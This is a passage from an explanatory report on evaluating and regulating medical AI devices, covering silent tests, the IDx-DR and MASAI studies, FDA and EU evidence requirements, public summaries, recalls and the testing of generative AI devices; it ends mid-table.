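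Rules for silent tests vary. Hospitals in Greater Manchester treated their test as a service evaluation, which did not need formal ethics approval. In New York, an ethics board approved the study and waived consent. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, American ethics boards can usually review such studies more quickly, but they must decide whether the software is a medical device, which would bring further requirements.

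Silent tests are also not yet standardised, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) announced an international group to write guidance on these tests. They consider the tests underused, particularly for checking whether software works equally well for different groups of local patients. Until there is an agreed method, "silently tested" can mean a careful comparison with laboratory results or little more than a check that the software runs.

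### Small supervised use on real patients

In the next stage, a few clinicians use the output on real patients while someone watches closely. Suppose one emergency department uses the collapsed-lung program for four weeks and takes 50 chest X-rays a day. About 28 of the 1,400 X-rays will show a collapsed lung. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the program will flag 25 of those and 137 others. That is far too few cases to show whether patients do better, but observers could find out that the night radiologist sorts her list by arrival time and never sees the flags, or that everybody opened flagged X-rays immediately in the first week but had stopped by the fourth. They couldn't learn this from a silent test, because nobody reacts to the software during one.

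Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, set out what researchers should report about early clinical studies of AI decision support. The guideline, called DECIDE-AI, was developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. It concentrates on usefulness at small scale, safety, how people work with the software, and preparation for a larger trial. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage with phase 1 and 2 drug trials, in which researchers look for harm and early signs of benefit before testing a drug on large numbers of patients.

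Unlike a drug, software may change during the study. For example, an engineer might enlarge the flag after two weeks because radiologists overlook it. Such changes are an advantage at this stage, provided the researchers record which version they used for each patient. DECIDE-AI covers only software that supports a clinician's decision, not products that work alone. It is also a reporting guideline and does not set a study design or a pass mark, so a company could follow all 27 items and report that its product failed.

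### The IDx-DR study

A prospective accuracy study enrols new patients, applies the software and the reference standard to each, and counts the errors. A small live evaluation usually cannot count misses reliably, because in ordinary care doctors might not do further tests on patients the software has cleared.

The best-known example is the study behind IDx-DR, the diabetic retinopathy software that the FDA authorised in April 2018 as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), it recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in 12 months.

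*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The developers froze the software beforehand. Existing clinic staff took the retinal photographs after four hours of training, while certified photographers took a wider set of images and a retinal scan for the reference standard. The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants, 198 of whom had more than mild diabetic retinopathy.

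| Measure | Goal set in advance | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

The measured sensitivity beat the 85% goal, but the lower end of its interval was below it. The software would therefore have missed the goal under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which recommends judging by the less favourable end of the interval. The study also had to rule out a lower level of performance, and Abràmoff and colleagues report that it would have done so even if the software had been wrong about all 40 participants who lacked a complete reference reading. The software gave no answer for another 33 participants because their pictures were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. If those 10 count as misses, the software found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%.

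An almost identical version had shown a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop. The new reference standard covered more than twice as much of the retina, so it included disease outside the area the software examined. Clinic staff took poorer pictures than professional photographers, and the participants were less carefully selected. A developer that had tested only on stored images would have advertised the higher figure, believing it to be accurate.

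The study had no control group and did not measure whether participants kept their sight. That was reasonable for this disease, because doctors already knew that early treatment of diabetic retinopathy prevents blindness, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined on schedule. If the software finds the disease in people who would otherwise have had no examination, the benefit follows from earlier research, assuming those people then see a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that the evidence for early detection is weaker for glaucoma, another cause of blindness, so the same argument would not work there.

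*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists a later randomised trial and post-market studies of the product, which is now also sold as LumineticsCore. Innolitics' *K213037* (2022) records that the FDA cleared version 2.3 on the basis of the original study's images from 2018, on which the new version had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. The company did not have to recruit 900 more people, but each reuse of the same images makes the result a little less trustworthy.

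### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial can show what would have happened to similar patients without the software, which even a large accuracy study cannot. For example, MASAI, a Swedish trial of software for breast cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

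The software was already on sale, so the trial was not a condition of reaching the market. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies it as version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial.

According to earlier results in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the group with the software had 29% more cancers detected, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers at screening does not always help, because some would never have made the woman ill. A better sign of benefit is a fall in interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds. These include cancers that the screening missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards.

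Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The MASAI trial tested whether interval cancers were no more than 20% more common with the software. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the software passed. This does not prove that the software reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes no change. *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, published by AusDoc, therefore overstates the result in its title. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall from 1.76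 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

The case for the software is still strong. Radiologists did much less reading, sensitivity rose, specificity stayed the same, and interval cancers were no more common within the chosen margin. The gain in sensitivity was for invasive cancers, not for those that had not spread into surrounding tissue, so the extra cancers found are less likely to have been mostly harmless. However, the result applies to replacing one of two readers. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so giving that radiologist the same software would be a different change.

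### Should regulators require randomised trials before sale?

The main argument for compulsory trials is that accurate software often fails to benefit patients, as happened with older mammography software in the United States. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't help if the doctor acts on it too late. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper, argues that developers should start from the patient outcome they want and work backwards, including when they choose what the model should predict.

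Regulators should also require a trial before sale because one is harder to arrange afterwards. A company has a strong motive to pay for a trial if it can't sell the product without one. Once the product is on sale, that motive is much weaker because a disappointing result could end its sales. Hospitals that already rely on the product may also be unwilling to withhold it from half their patients for a trial. Of the 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States by December 2025, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

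Critics of a general trial requirement point first to cost, which depends heavily on the endpoint. Suppose 1% of patients with a collapsed lung die, and the program would reduce this to 0.8%. A trial would need about 35,000 of these patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, filling both groups would take about 3.5 million X-rays. No small company could run such a trial, and a large one probably wouldn't.

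Waiting time is a much easier endpoint. If the program cuts the average wait for these patients from 90 minutes to 60, and waits have a standard deviation of 90 minutes, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 90² / 30² ≈ 141.

The trial would need about 14,000 X-rays in total, which a hospital taking 100 a day would produce in five months. The company would have to switch the program on or off for whole weeks at a time, because if it flagged only half the X-rays in a shared queue, the flagged ones would push the others back and make the program look better than it is. Switching by week would raise the number of X-rays needed, since those from the same week have the same staff and workload, but the trial would still be affordable. Cost is therefore a fairly weak objection to trials that measure what the product claims to do, though it is a good one to trials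 that measure deaths.

Delay is a more general problem with full trials. Nearly five years passed between the first woman joining the MASAI trial and its final results. If the Swedish authorities had kept the software off the market until then, patients elsewhere would have missed whatever benefit it offers, but they would also have avoided any harm from its faults.

Developers also change their software faster than researchers can finish trials. Suppose the collapsed-lung company improves its model halfway through a trial, and sensitivity rises from 85% to 93%. The trial would report an average of 89%, which describes neither version. If the company keeps the old version throughout, the result will be clear but may apply to a product it no longer sells. Reporting standards make such changes visible but don't solve the problem. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration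 in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, describes two of them, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for trial reports. A practical answer is to run the trial on one version and then show on stored cases that the next is at least as accurate, as the makers of IDx-DR did with their accuracy study. This works if better accuracy means at least equal benefit, which is less certain when the new version also changes what clinicians see.

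Some products, such as IDx-DR, do not need a trial because their benefit follows from their accuracy. Accuracy alone cannot establish the benefit of a program that predicts sepsis, which depends on whether nurses respond to the alert, whether the patient was already receiving antibiotics, and how many false alarms the ward will tolerate.

In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive main result. This is weak evidence about the more than a thousand products that nobody has tested in a trial, because developers probably choose their most promising products for trials and researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

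Regulators should therefore ask for trials of some products but not all. They should ask for one where there is real doubt about whether correct output leads to better care, and where a mistake would be serious. For the collapsed-lung program, it is reasonable to ask for a trial of waiting times.

### The CORE-MD score

CORE-MD, the European project for which Rademakers and colleagues wrote their report, has proposed a way of deciding how much evidence each product needs. Its final version scores a product from 1 to 3 on each of four questions, so the total runs from 4 to 12. For the collapsed-lung program, the scores might be:

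| Question | If it prioritises | If it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to establish and check the link between the output and the condition? | 1 | 1 |
| How far did the test data differ from the training data? (1 means tests at other hospitals, on other machines and patients) | 1 | 1 |
| How serious is the condition? | 3 | 3 |
| How much does the output decide? (1 means it only informs) | 2 | 3 |
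| Total | 7 | 8 |

Partial scores count as well as the total. The developer should do an extended clinical evaluation before sale if the scores for the last two questions add up to 5 or more, or if those two and the score for test data add up to 6 or more. A product below these limits could reach the market after a pilot study, with conditions and further study afterwards. For a product with the maximum score of 12, such as software that chooses treatment in a critical illness without outside testing or any human check, the evaluation would probably include a randomised trial.

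Both versions of the collapsed-lung program would need the extended evaluation, since each scores at least 3 + 2 = 5. The FDA requires much less of triage software. The company would have an incentive to argue that its flag only informs the radiologist, because that would lower the score to 3 + 1 = 4 and allow lighter evidence if the program did well in outside testing. A single word in the intended use could therefore determine whether the company has to run a comparative study.

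The project consulted a panel of clinical experts, of whom 90% supported matching evidence to risk and benefit, and 80% supported using a score. The project's members concede that the score may look too simple and say that researchers should now test it. It has no official status, although the EU funded the project and its members have presented the score to the European working groups that write guidance for device companies. The score also leaves out how well doctors can treat the disease once they find it, which mattered a great deal for IDx-DR. Two programs could get the same score even if one detects a disease with an effective treatment and the other a disease with none, and only the first could reasonably rely on evidence of accuracy alone.

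## What must developers report, and what do the public records show?

Developers give the regulator a long confidential file. Hospitals, researchers and patients see only a public summary of a few pages and any journal article the developer chooses to publish, though customers also get the manual. Researchers who survey medical AI nearly always work from the public documents, so a gap in their data may mean that the developer did not run a test, or only that it published nothing about it.

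### The file the FDA reviews

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued on 7 January 2025, gives the most detailed list of what belongs in the confidential file. It is still a draft as of December 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the second-priority list, but Taylor reports that the agency has since moved it to the top-priority list.

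McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two major trade associations considered the FDA's draft at least partly redundant. They are right about risk assessment and software testing, which the agency's general software guidance already covers, but the sections on data and models are mostly new.

Even a draft can affect what developers submit, because reviewers may ask for any information they need to judge a product. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the FDA's device centre, Michelle Tarver, described training on data that reflect the intended patients as a requirement, although the draft only recommends it. The collapsed-lung company would be wise to follow the draft's outline:

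| Part of the file | What the company would supply |
|---|---|
| Device description | A statement that the product uses AI, its inputs and outputs, who uses it and when, and which settings a hospital can change |
| User interface and labelling | Pictures or a video of the reading queue, and the manual |
| Risk assessment | Hazards from installation to daily use, including a radiologist misunderstanding a missing flag |
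| Data management | Where the training and test X-rays came from, who labelled them, and how the company kept them apart |
| Model description and development | The type of model, how the company trained it, and why it chose a threshold of 50 |
| Validation | Study protocols, the statistical plan, results for all patients and for subgroups, and tests with users |
| Performance monitoring | How the company would notice a fall in accuracy after sale |
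| Cybersecurity | Threats particular to the model, and the results of security tests |
| Public summary | The account that the FDA will publish |

The FDA wants the model description to be detailed enough to "enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". A company that started from a model trained by someone else should also name the data used to train that model. For clinical studies, the FDA asks the company to account for every patient enrolled and explain every change to the protocol.

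The device description has to cover settings because a hospital can change the product's accuracy without changing the model. In the test of 100 X-rays, raising the threshold from 50 to 80 cut sensitivity from 90% to 60%. If an administrator makes that change, the radiologists using the product need to know. The FDA therefore asks who can change a setting, what qualifications they need, and how users can tell which setting is active.

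The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) unless the rule for that type of product calls for one, but it can require one as a condition of premarket approval.

### The European questionnaire

The nearest European equivalent is a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, published jointly in November 2024 by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, and IG-NB, a group of German notified bodies. It covers intended use, data collection, labelling, training, evaluation, release and monitoring after sale. Like the FDA's draft, it is not binding, but a developer that cannot answer its questions will probably struggle to get a certificate.

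The two documents cover mostly the same topics and differ mainly in emphasis. The FDA mostly asks for a description and a result, such as how many radiologists labelled the X-rays and how often they disagreed. The notified bodies also ask about the developer's procedures, such as how it decides who is qualified to label X-rays and how it records the decision. This fits the notified bodies' role of inspecting a developer's quality system, which the FDA generally does not assess when it reviews a 510(k).

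A European submission is also less likely to result in a public document. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The collapsed-lung program would probably be in class IIb, so the company could sell it across the EU without publishing any test results. If a version that ruled out collapsed lungs ended up in class III, the company would have to publish a summary. Europe also has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's, according to Windecker and colleagues, so the surveys below all use American records.

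### What a buyer can read

For nearly all American AI devices, the main public document is the 510(k) summary, which the developer writes and the FDA posts online. The summary must include enough detail to show why the FDA found the product equivalent to its predicate. A developer can instead file a 510(k) statement, promising to send the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. For De Novo and premarket approval, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision.

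In its draft, the FDA recommends that a public summary of an AI device include:

- a statement that the device uses AI, and how;
- the class of model and its limitations;
- the size and source of the training and test data, the patients' demographics, and how the developer kept the two sets independent;
- the statistical uncertainty of the results;
- any plan for updating the model.

Developers may leave out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and anything that identifies patients.

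The labelling should contain more, including accuracy for important subgroups and at each available setting, and all known limitations. One limitation the FDA gives as an example is training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. That may not justify a formal warning, but a doctor would want to know it when the software suggests that diagnosis. But the FDA does not routinely post the labelling of cleared devices, so a hospital may have to ask the seller for it before buying.

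The FDA also suggests a model card, a short standard description of a model that lets readers find the same facts in the same place for every product. It is optional. A card for the collapsed-lung program might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Moves adult emergency chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung up the reading queue |
| Not for | Ruling out a collapsed lung, or patients under 18 |
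| Training data | 200,000 X-rays |
| Test data | 600 X-rays, 200 with a collapsed lung, from three US hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Reference standard | Three chest radiologists, reading independently |
| Sensitivity | 90% (95% interval 85% to 94%) |
| Specificity | 90% (87% to 93%) |
| Flags that are right if 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung | About 16% |
| Weak points | Found 140 of 143 large collapses but only 40 of 57 small ones; few patients over 85; not tested on patients lying flat |

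The last two rows, which a sales brochure would leave out, show a hospital that most flags will be false and that the program misses almost a third of small collapses.

The FDA notes research showing that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding. But more trust is good only when the product's performance justifies it. A card that gave the 90% figures and omitted the last two rows could lead radiologists to rely on the program too much. A standard card therefore needs to specify which results the developer must include.

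### Journal articles and STARD-AI

A journal article can describe a test at much greater length than a summary, and outside experts usually review it. Researchers have agreed on checklists to keep such articles from omitting important details. Most developers run accuracy studies, for which the usual checklist is STARD 2015. It has 30 items and applies to any diagnostic test. In September 2025, Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues published an extension for AI, STARD-AI, in *Nature Medicine*. More than 240 people helped choose its 18 new or modified items.

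STARD-AI adds items on the data, the AI system, how the researchers evaluated it, and whether it works fairly for different groups. Under the older checklist, the company could describe its test patients, reference standard and sensitivity without mentioning the training data, so a reader would not learn that the training and test X-rays came from the same hospital. Under STARD-AI, the company should describe its datasets and how it used them, which would reveal this.

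The FDA's draft refers developers to CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI. STARD-AI came out eight months after the draft, so the final version could add it.

A company can follow every item on the STARD-AI checklist and still report a weak test, such as a study of 40 easy cases, though readers can then see that the cases were few and easy. The checklist also helps only if the company publishes an article. Lin and colleagues found no peer-reviewed research on 419 of 691 AI devices (61%). For those products, the public summary is probably the best evidence a hospital can get without asking the developer.

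### What the summaries contain

Lin and colleagues read the FDA's decision summaries for all 691 AI devices authorised by late July 2023. The table gives the share of devices for which they found each item.

| Item | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53% |
| Sample size | 47% |
| Whether the data were old or newly collected | 44% |
| Sensitivity | 24% |
| Number of sites | 18% |
| Results for subgroups, such as each sex | 9% |
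| AUC | 6% |
| Patients' demographics | 4.5% |
| Patient outcomes | Under 1% |

Six devices had a randomised trial. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300, with a range of 5 to 374,160. Lin and colleagues describe this number inconsistently, as the size of the training sample in their abstract but only as the sample size in their results.

Even a clearly reported sample size is of little use without the number of diseased cases. Suppose the collapsed-lung program was tested on 300 X-rays and the summary gives only that total. If 150 showed a collapsed lung and the program found 135, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a confidence interval of about 84% to 94%. If the 300 came from consecutive emergency patients, only about six would show a collapsed lung, and the program could find all six and still have a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

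Reporting has improved in some respects. Results for subgroups were available for 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 and 19.3% of those authorised from 2021 onwards. The share with data available online rose from 1.6% to 28.4%, but the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. A smaller share of the newer devices had journal articles, though researchers had had less time to write about them.

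The surveys may make public reporting look better than it is, because they start from the FDA's list, which can miss products whose summaries never mention AI.

### When a summary does not mention a test

Windecker and colleagues examined the public records of 903 devices authorised by the end of August 2024. They found a clinical study reported for 505 devices (56%), a statement that there was none for 218 (24%), and no information either way for 180 (20%). Other surveys often combine the last two groups. The true share with a clinical study could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on how many of the 180 had one.

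The same caution applies to the figures from Lin and colleagues. The FDA cleared many of the 691 devices without the developer publishing a sensitivity, but its reviewers may well have seen one. Still, a hospital cannot find the figure, which is a serious problem in itself. A hospital also can't tell whether its patients resemble the test patients without knowing who they were.

Some devices reach the market without a clinical study, and this is not always a fault. Lee, Jay and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found no clinical testing for 16 of 70 devices. Seven of the 70 went through a special 510(k), a quicker review that developers use for changes to their own products, and four of those had no clinical testing. If a company changes only how its program displays a flag, it has little reason to measure sensitivity again.

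But 12 of the 61 devices that went through the ordinary 510(k) review also had no clinical testing. These omissions are harder to excuse, because image-reading software can pass every technical check and still give wrong results for patients. The share of orthopaedic devices without clinical testing fell from 62% in 2017–2019 to less than 20% in 2022–2024.

Most of the clinical studies whose design could be identified used existing data. Windecker and colleagues could identify the design for 246 of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study. For 193 of these devices, the study used existing data; for 41, it enrolled new patients without random assignment; and for 12, it was randomised. The records for the other 259 devices mentioned a study but not its design.

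### Counting registered trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered clinical trials, a stronger form of evidence. Researchers register a trial by entering it in a public database, ideally before it starts, so others can see whether they later changed what they measured or never published the results.

Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 trials among 1,357 devices and describe them all as prospective, but their table classes four as retrospective, so probably only 30 were. Most of the trials were small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling no more than 500 people. Twenty-eight used accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome. Three measured how care was delivered, such as efficiency, and three measured something that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Only 12 had posted results in the registry, although some of the others may still have been running.

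Only three of the radiology devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of the 126 cardiovascular devices. This may be partly because radiology developers can test their software on a hospital's stored images, whereas some heart devices need to collect new signals from people wearing them.

These counts are almost certainly too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials by collecting registry numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so they would miss any trial whose number the developer left out or that began after the FDA had authorised the product. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies among only 903 devices, which suggests that many developers ran such studies without a registration that this method could detect.

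The undercount does not change the main conclusion. Even if the true number of devices with a trial of patient outcomes were ten times higher, it would be 30 out of 1,357, or about 2%. The paper's title states that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", but three is the number for which the researchers found a registered trial.

### What recalls can and cannot show

If weak testing lets bad products onto the market, products with less evidence should have more problems after sale. Researchers have looked for this pattern in recalls. In the United States, a recall means that a company corrects or removes a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces. A software recall is often an update, and hospitals may keep using the product throughout.

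Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had examined. Companies had recalled 43 (4.8%), half of those within about 15 months of authorisation.

| Group | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
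| Records do not say | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. The last two rows show a larger difference between devices with and without hardware, which has little to do with clinical testing. Hardware includes motors, cables and batteries that can fail. If 57% of the devices without a study contained hardware, compared with 5% of those with a study, the hardware would explain the whole threefold gap in recalls. A smaller imbalance would explain part of it.

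Ren and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounts for hardware, medical field, time on the market and reported problems. For a typical radiology machine with AI and no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Both estimates have wide intervals that overlap almost completely. For devices whose records did not say whether there was a study, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with a study (interval 0.84 to 3.52). The data are compatible with no difference, although Ren and colleagues present the result as an increased risk.

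The model may also understate the effect of testing because it adjusts for problems that users reported after sale. Poor testing could have caused some of those problems, and adjusting for them would then remove part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

Recalls are also hard to interpret because their causes vary. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 devices, including 27 recalls of one device. The causes included a short battery life, a probe handle that could crack, and scanner noise loud enough to damage hearing. Software was involved in 85 recalls (75%), but often in ways that a test of accuracy would not detect, such as images lost or sent to the wrong patient's record. One entry describes software whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis, a fault that a better clinical test might have caught.

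Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used the device were the most common type, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled products. Tests with users are more likely to find those problems than tests on a larger set of X-rays.

An absence of recalls is weak evidence too. None of the 70 orthopaedic devices had been recalled, including the 16 without clinical testing. But if untested devices have a 7.8% chance of recall, as in the table above, there is a 27% chance that none of 16 would be recalled. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, and a missed diagnosis is much harder to notice than a cracked handle. If the collapsed-lung program and the radiologist both miss a small collapse, nobody will report the program.

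Recall records are still useful to a hospital considering a particular product. Windecker and colleagues note that US rules allow a developer to use a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate. A buyer can look up the predicate in the 510(k) summary, find out why it was recalled, and ask the developer whether the new product has the same fault.

### How much should developers publish?

Developers have some good reasons for keeping parts of the file secret. A description detailed enough for an expert to rebuild the model would be very valuable to a competitor. The code and training images may have cost millions of dollars, and contracts with hospitals may forbid the company to share the images. Reporting results for small subgroups can also raise privacy concerns if the summary names the hospital and the patients have a rare disease.

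Another objection concerns the 510(k) route. If the collapsed-lung company publishes a thorough account of its test, a rival can name the program as its predicate and copy the study design. The rival saves money and the first company gets nothing in return, which may discourage some companies from doing more than the minimum.

These arguments apply much less to test results than to the model, because knowing that the program found 40 of 57 small collapses would not help anyone build it. In its draft, the FDA already makes roughly the right distinction, since it asks for the class of model in the public summary and keeps the full description in the file. Publishing the results would also take little extra work, because the company has to calculate most of them for the reviewers anyway.

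NeurocareAI's summary for CXRDetectAI, which includes the low AUC for Black patients, shows that a developer can publish a great deal and still protect its model. It also shows the weakness of leaving disclosure to developers. A competitor that never measured accuracy in Black patients, or kept the result in the confidential file, would look better to a hospital comparing the two summaries and could win the sale.

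A common minimum for every public summary would remove that penalty. Each summary should include the number of test cases with and without the disease, the number of hospitals, the patients' age, sex and race, accuracy with confidence intervals for each main subgroup, and the cases left out. Developers that did no clinical study should state this in the summary and give the reason. Hospitals can already ask for much of this information before they buy, and a large one may get it under a confidentiality agreement. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, and patients whose X-rays the program has scored cannot negotiate for the information at all.

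## How can generative AI software be tested before sale?

A developer can report the collapsed-lung program's accuracy in a short public summary because each X-ray either gets a flag or does not, so anyone can count the errors. Generative AI software instead produces new text or images, usually in reply to whatever the user types. Most of it runs on a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Generative software has no operating threshold, and sensitivity and specificity cover only a small part of what it can get wrong.

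Suppose the collapsed-lung company builds a chat assistant that answers in sentences. An emergency doctor opens an X-ray and asks whether the lung has collapsed, how large the collapse is, and whether the patient can fly home tomorrow. According to MedTech Dive, Aidoc and a subsidiary of the American group Radiology Partners are each developing related features that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. The FDA has granted both a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a developer quicker access to reviewers but no permission to sell.

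### Why the usual test fits badly

The usual test runs a product on a sample of the inputs it will receive in use. The collapsed-lung program always answers the same question about the same kind of picture, so a few hundred X-rays make a reasonable sample. But a doctor can ask the assistant anything. If the company writes one question on each of 50 topics, words it in 20 ways and asks it about 40 kinds of patient, it has 40,000 opening questions before it tests any follow-up messages. The FDA accepts that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

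The same question can also get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. For example, flying with a collapsed lung is dangerous because trapped air expands at altitude. Suppose an AI assistant says so 98 times out of 100 and otherwise says that flying is fine. A tester who asks once will probably see a good answer, and she would have to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad one at least once.

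Errors add up over a long conversation. If each reply has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the mistakes are unrelated, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one. But mistakes are often related. If the assistant names the wrong lung in its second reply, it may go on discussing the wrong lung until the doctor notices.

Many questions have no single right answer. One doctor would treat a small lung collapse in a patient who breathes comfortably, and another would watch and wait. Two answers can also both be true, but only one may tell the patient to come back if her breathing gets worse, so someone has to judge how much the omission matters.

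Finally, the company probably does not own the underlying model, because most medical developers build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and rents out. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that developers may know little about how the owner trained the model or when it will change. The collapsed-lung company can freeze its own code but may not be able to freeze a model on another company's servers. It also can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.

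### UpDoc and the fixed dosing rule

One product already on the market avoids most of these problems by keeping the conversation separate from the medical decision. UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Patients speak or type their blood sugar readings, and the app tells them what dose to take under a plan their clinician has set. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) route (K253281), with an earlier insulin-dosing program, d-Nav, as the predicate.

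UpDoc describes the product as the first cleared software with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. But a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites 2024 press reports that named OpenAI's GPT-4 among the product's language models, but finds no model named in the FDA's public records. The officials may regard the dose calculation as the device and the conversation as a way of entering data, but neither side has publicly explained the discrepancy.

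The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "not applicable." The FDA relied instead on usability studies and the software file. In the usability studies, patients and clinicians showed that they could carry out the critical tasks safely. The software file included requirements, test protocols, a risk analysis and security measures. The FDA also cleared a plan for future changes, under which no update may change the dosing rules.

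This evidence makes sense for the dose calculation, because a fixed rule gives the same dose for the same readings and the company can test it like any other code. The evidence is weaker for the conversation. If a patient says that her sugar was 92 before breakfast and 190 after lunch, and the software records 190 as the reading before breakfast, the dose will be too high even though the rule works correctly. If the company tried 1,000 spoken readings and found no such error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.37%, or about one wrong reading a year for a patient who reports daily. The decision summary gives no error rate for this step.

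A randomised trial at Stanford University tested an earlier voice-based program for adjusting insulin, but the trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4. It could support the idea of adjusting insulin by conversation, but it could not show that later language models are accurate.

Innolitics advises developers who want the 510(k) route to copy this arrangement, in which the model handles the conversation and a fixed rule determines the answer. That is sound advice where medicine has such a rule, but the chat assistant cannot answer every question with a formula. Whether a particular patient can fly home also depends on what her X-ray shows and what treatment she has had, and she may then ask about something else.

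### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions for comment. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA says it changes no policy and sets no expectations for applications. It leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October.

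Formal FDA policy on generative AI devices could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance documents followed years later. Until the FDA issues that policy, a company that applies to sell a chat assistant is subject to the same law as any other device maker.

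The FDA begins with risk, which it would judge by how independently the software acts and how much harm, from limited to severe, would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing somebody to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples of how risk varies by use. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only provides text. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke drug can kill.

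The company's chat assistant would probably land in several places, depending on what it says and to whom:

| What the assistant does | Independence | Harm if it is wrong |
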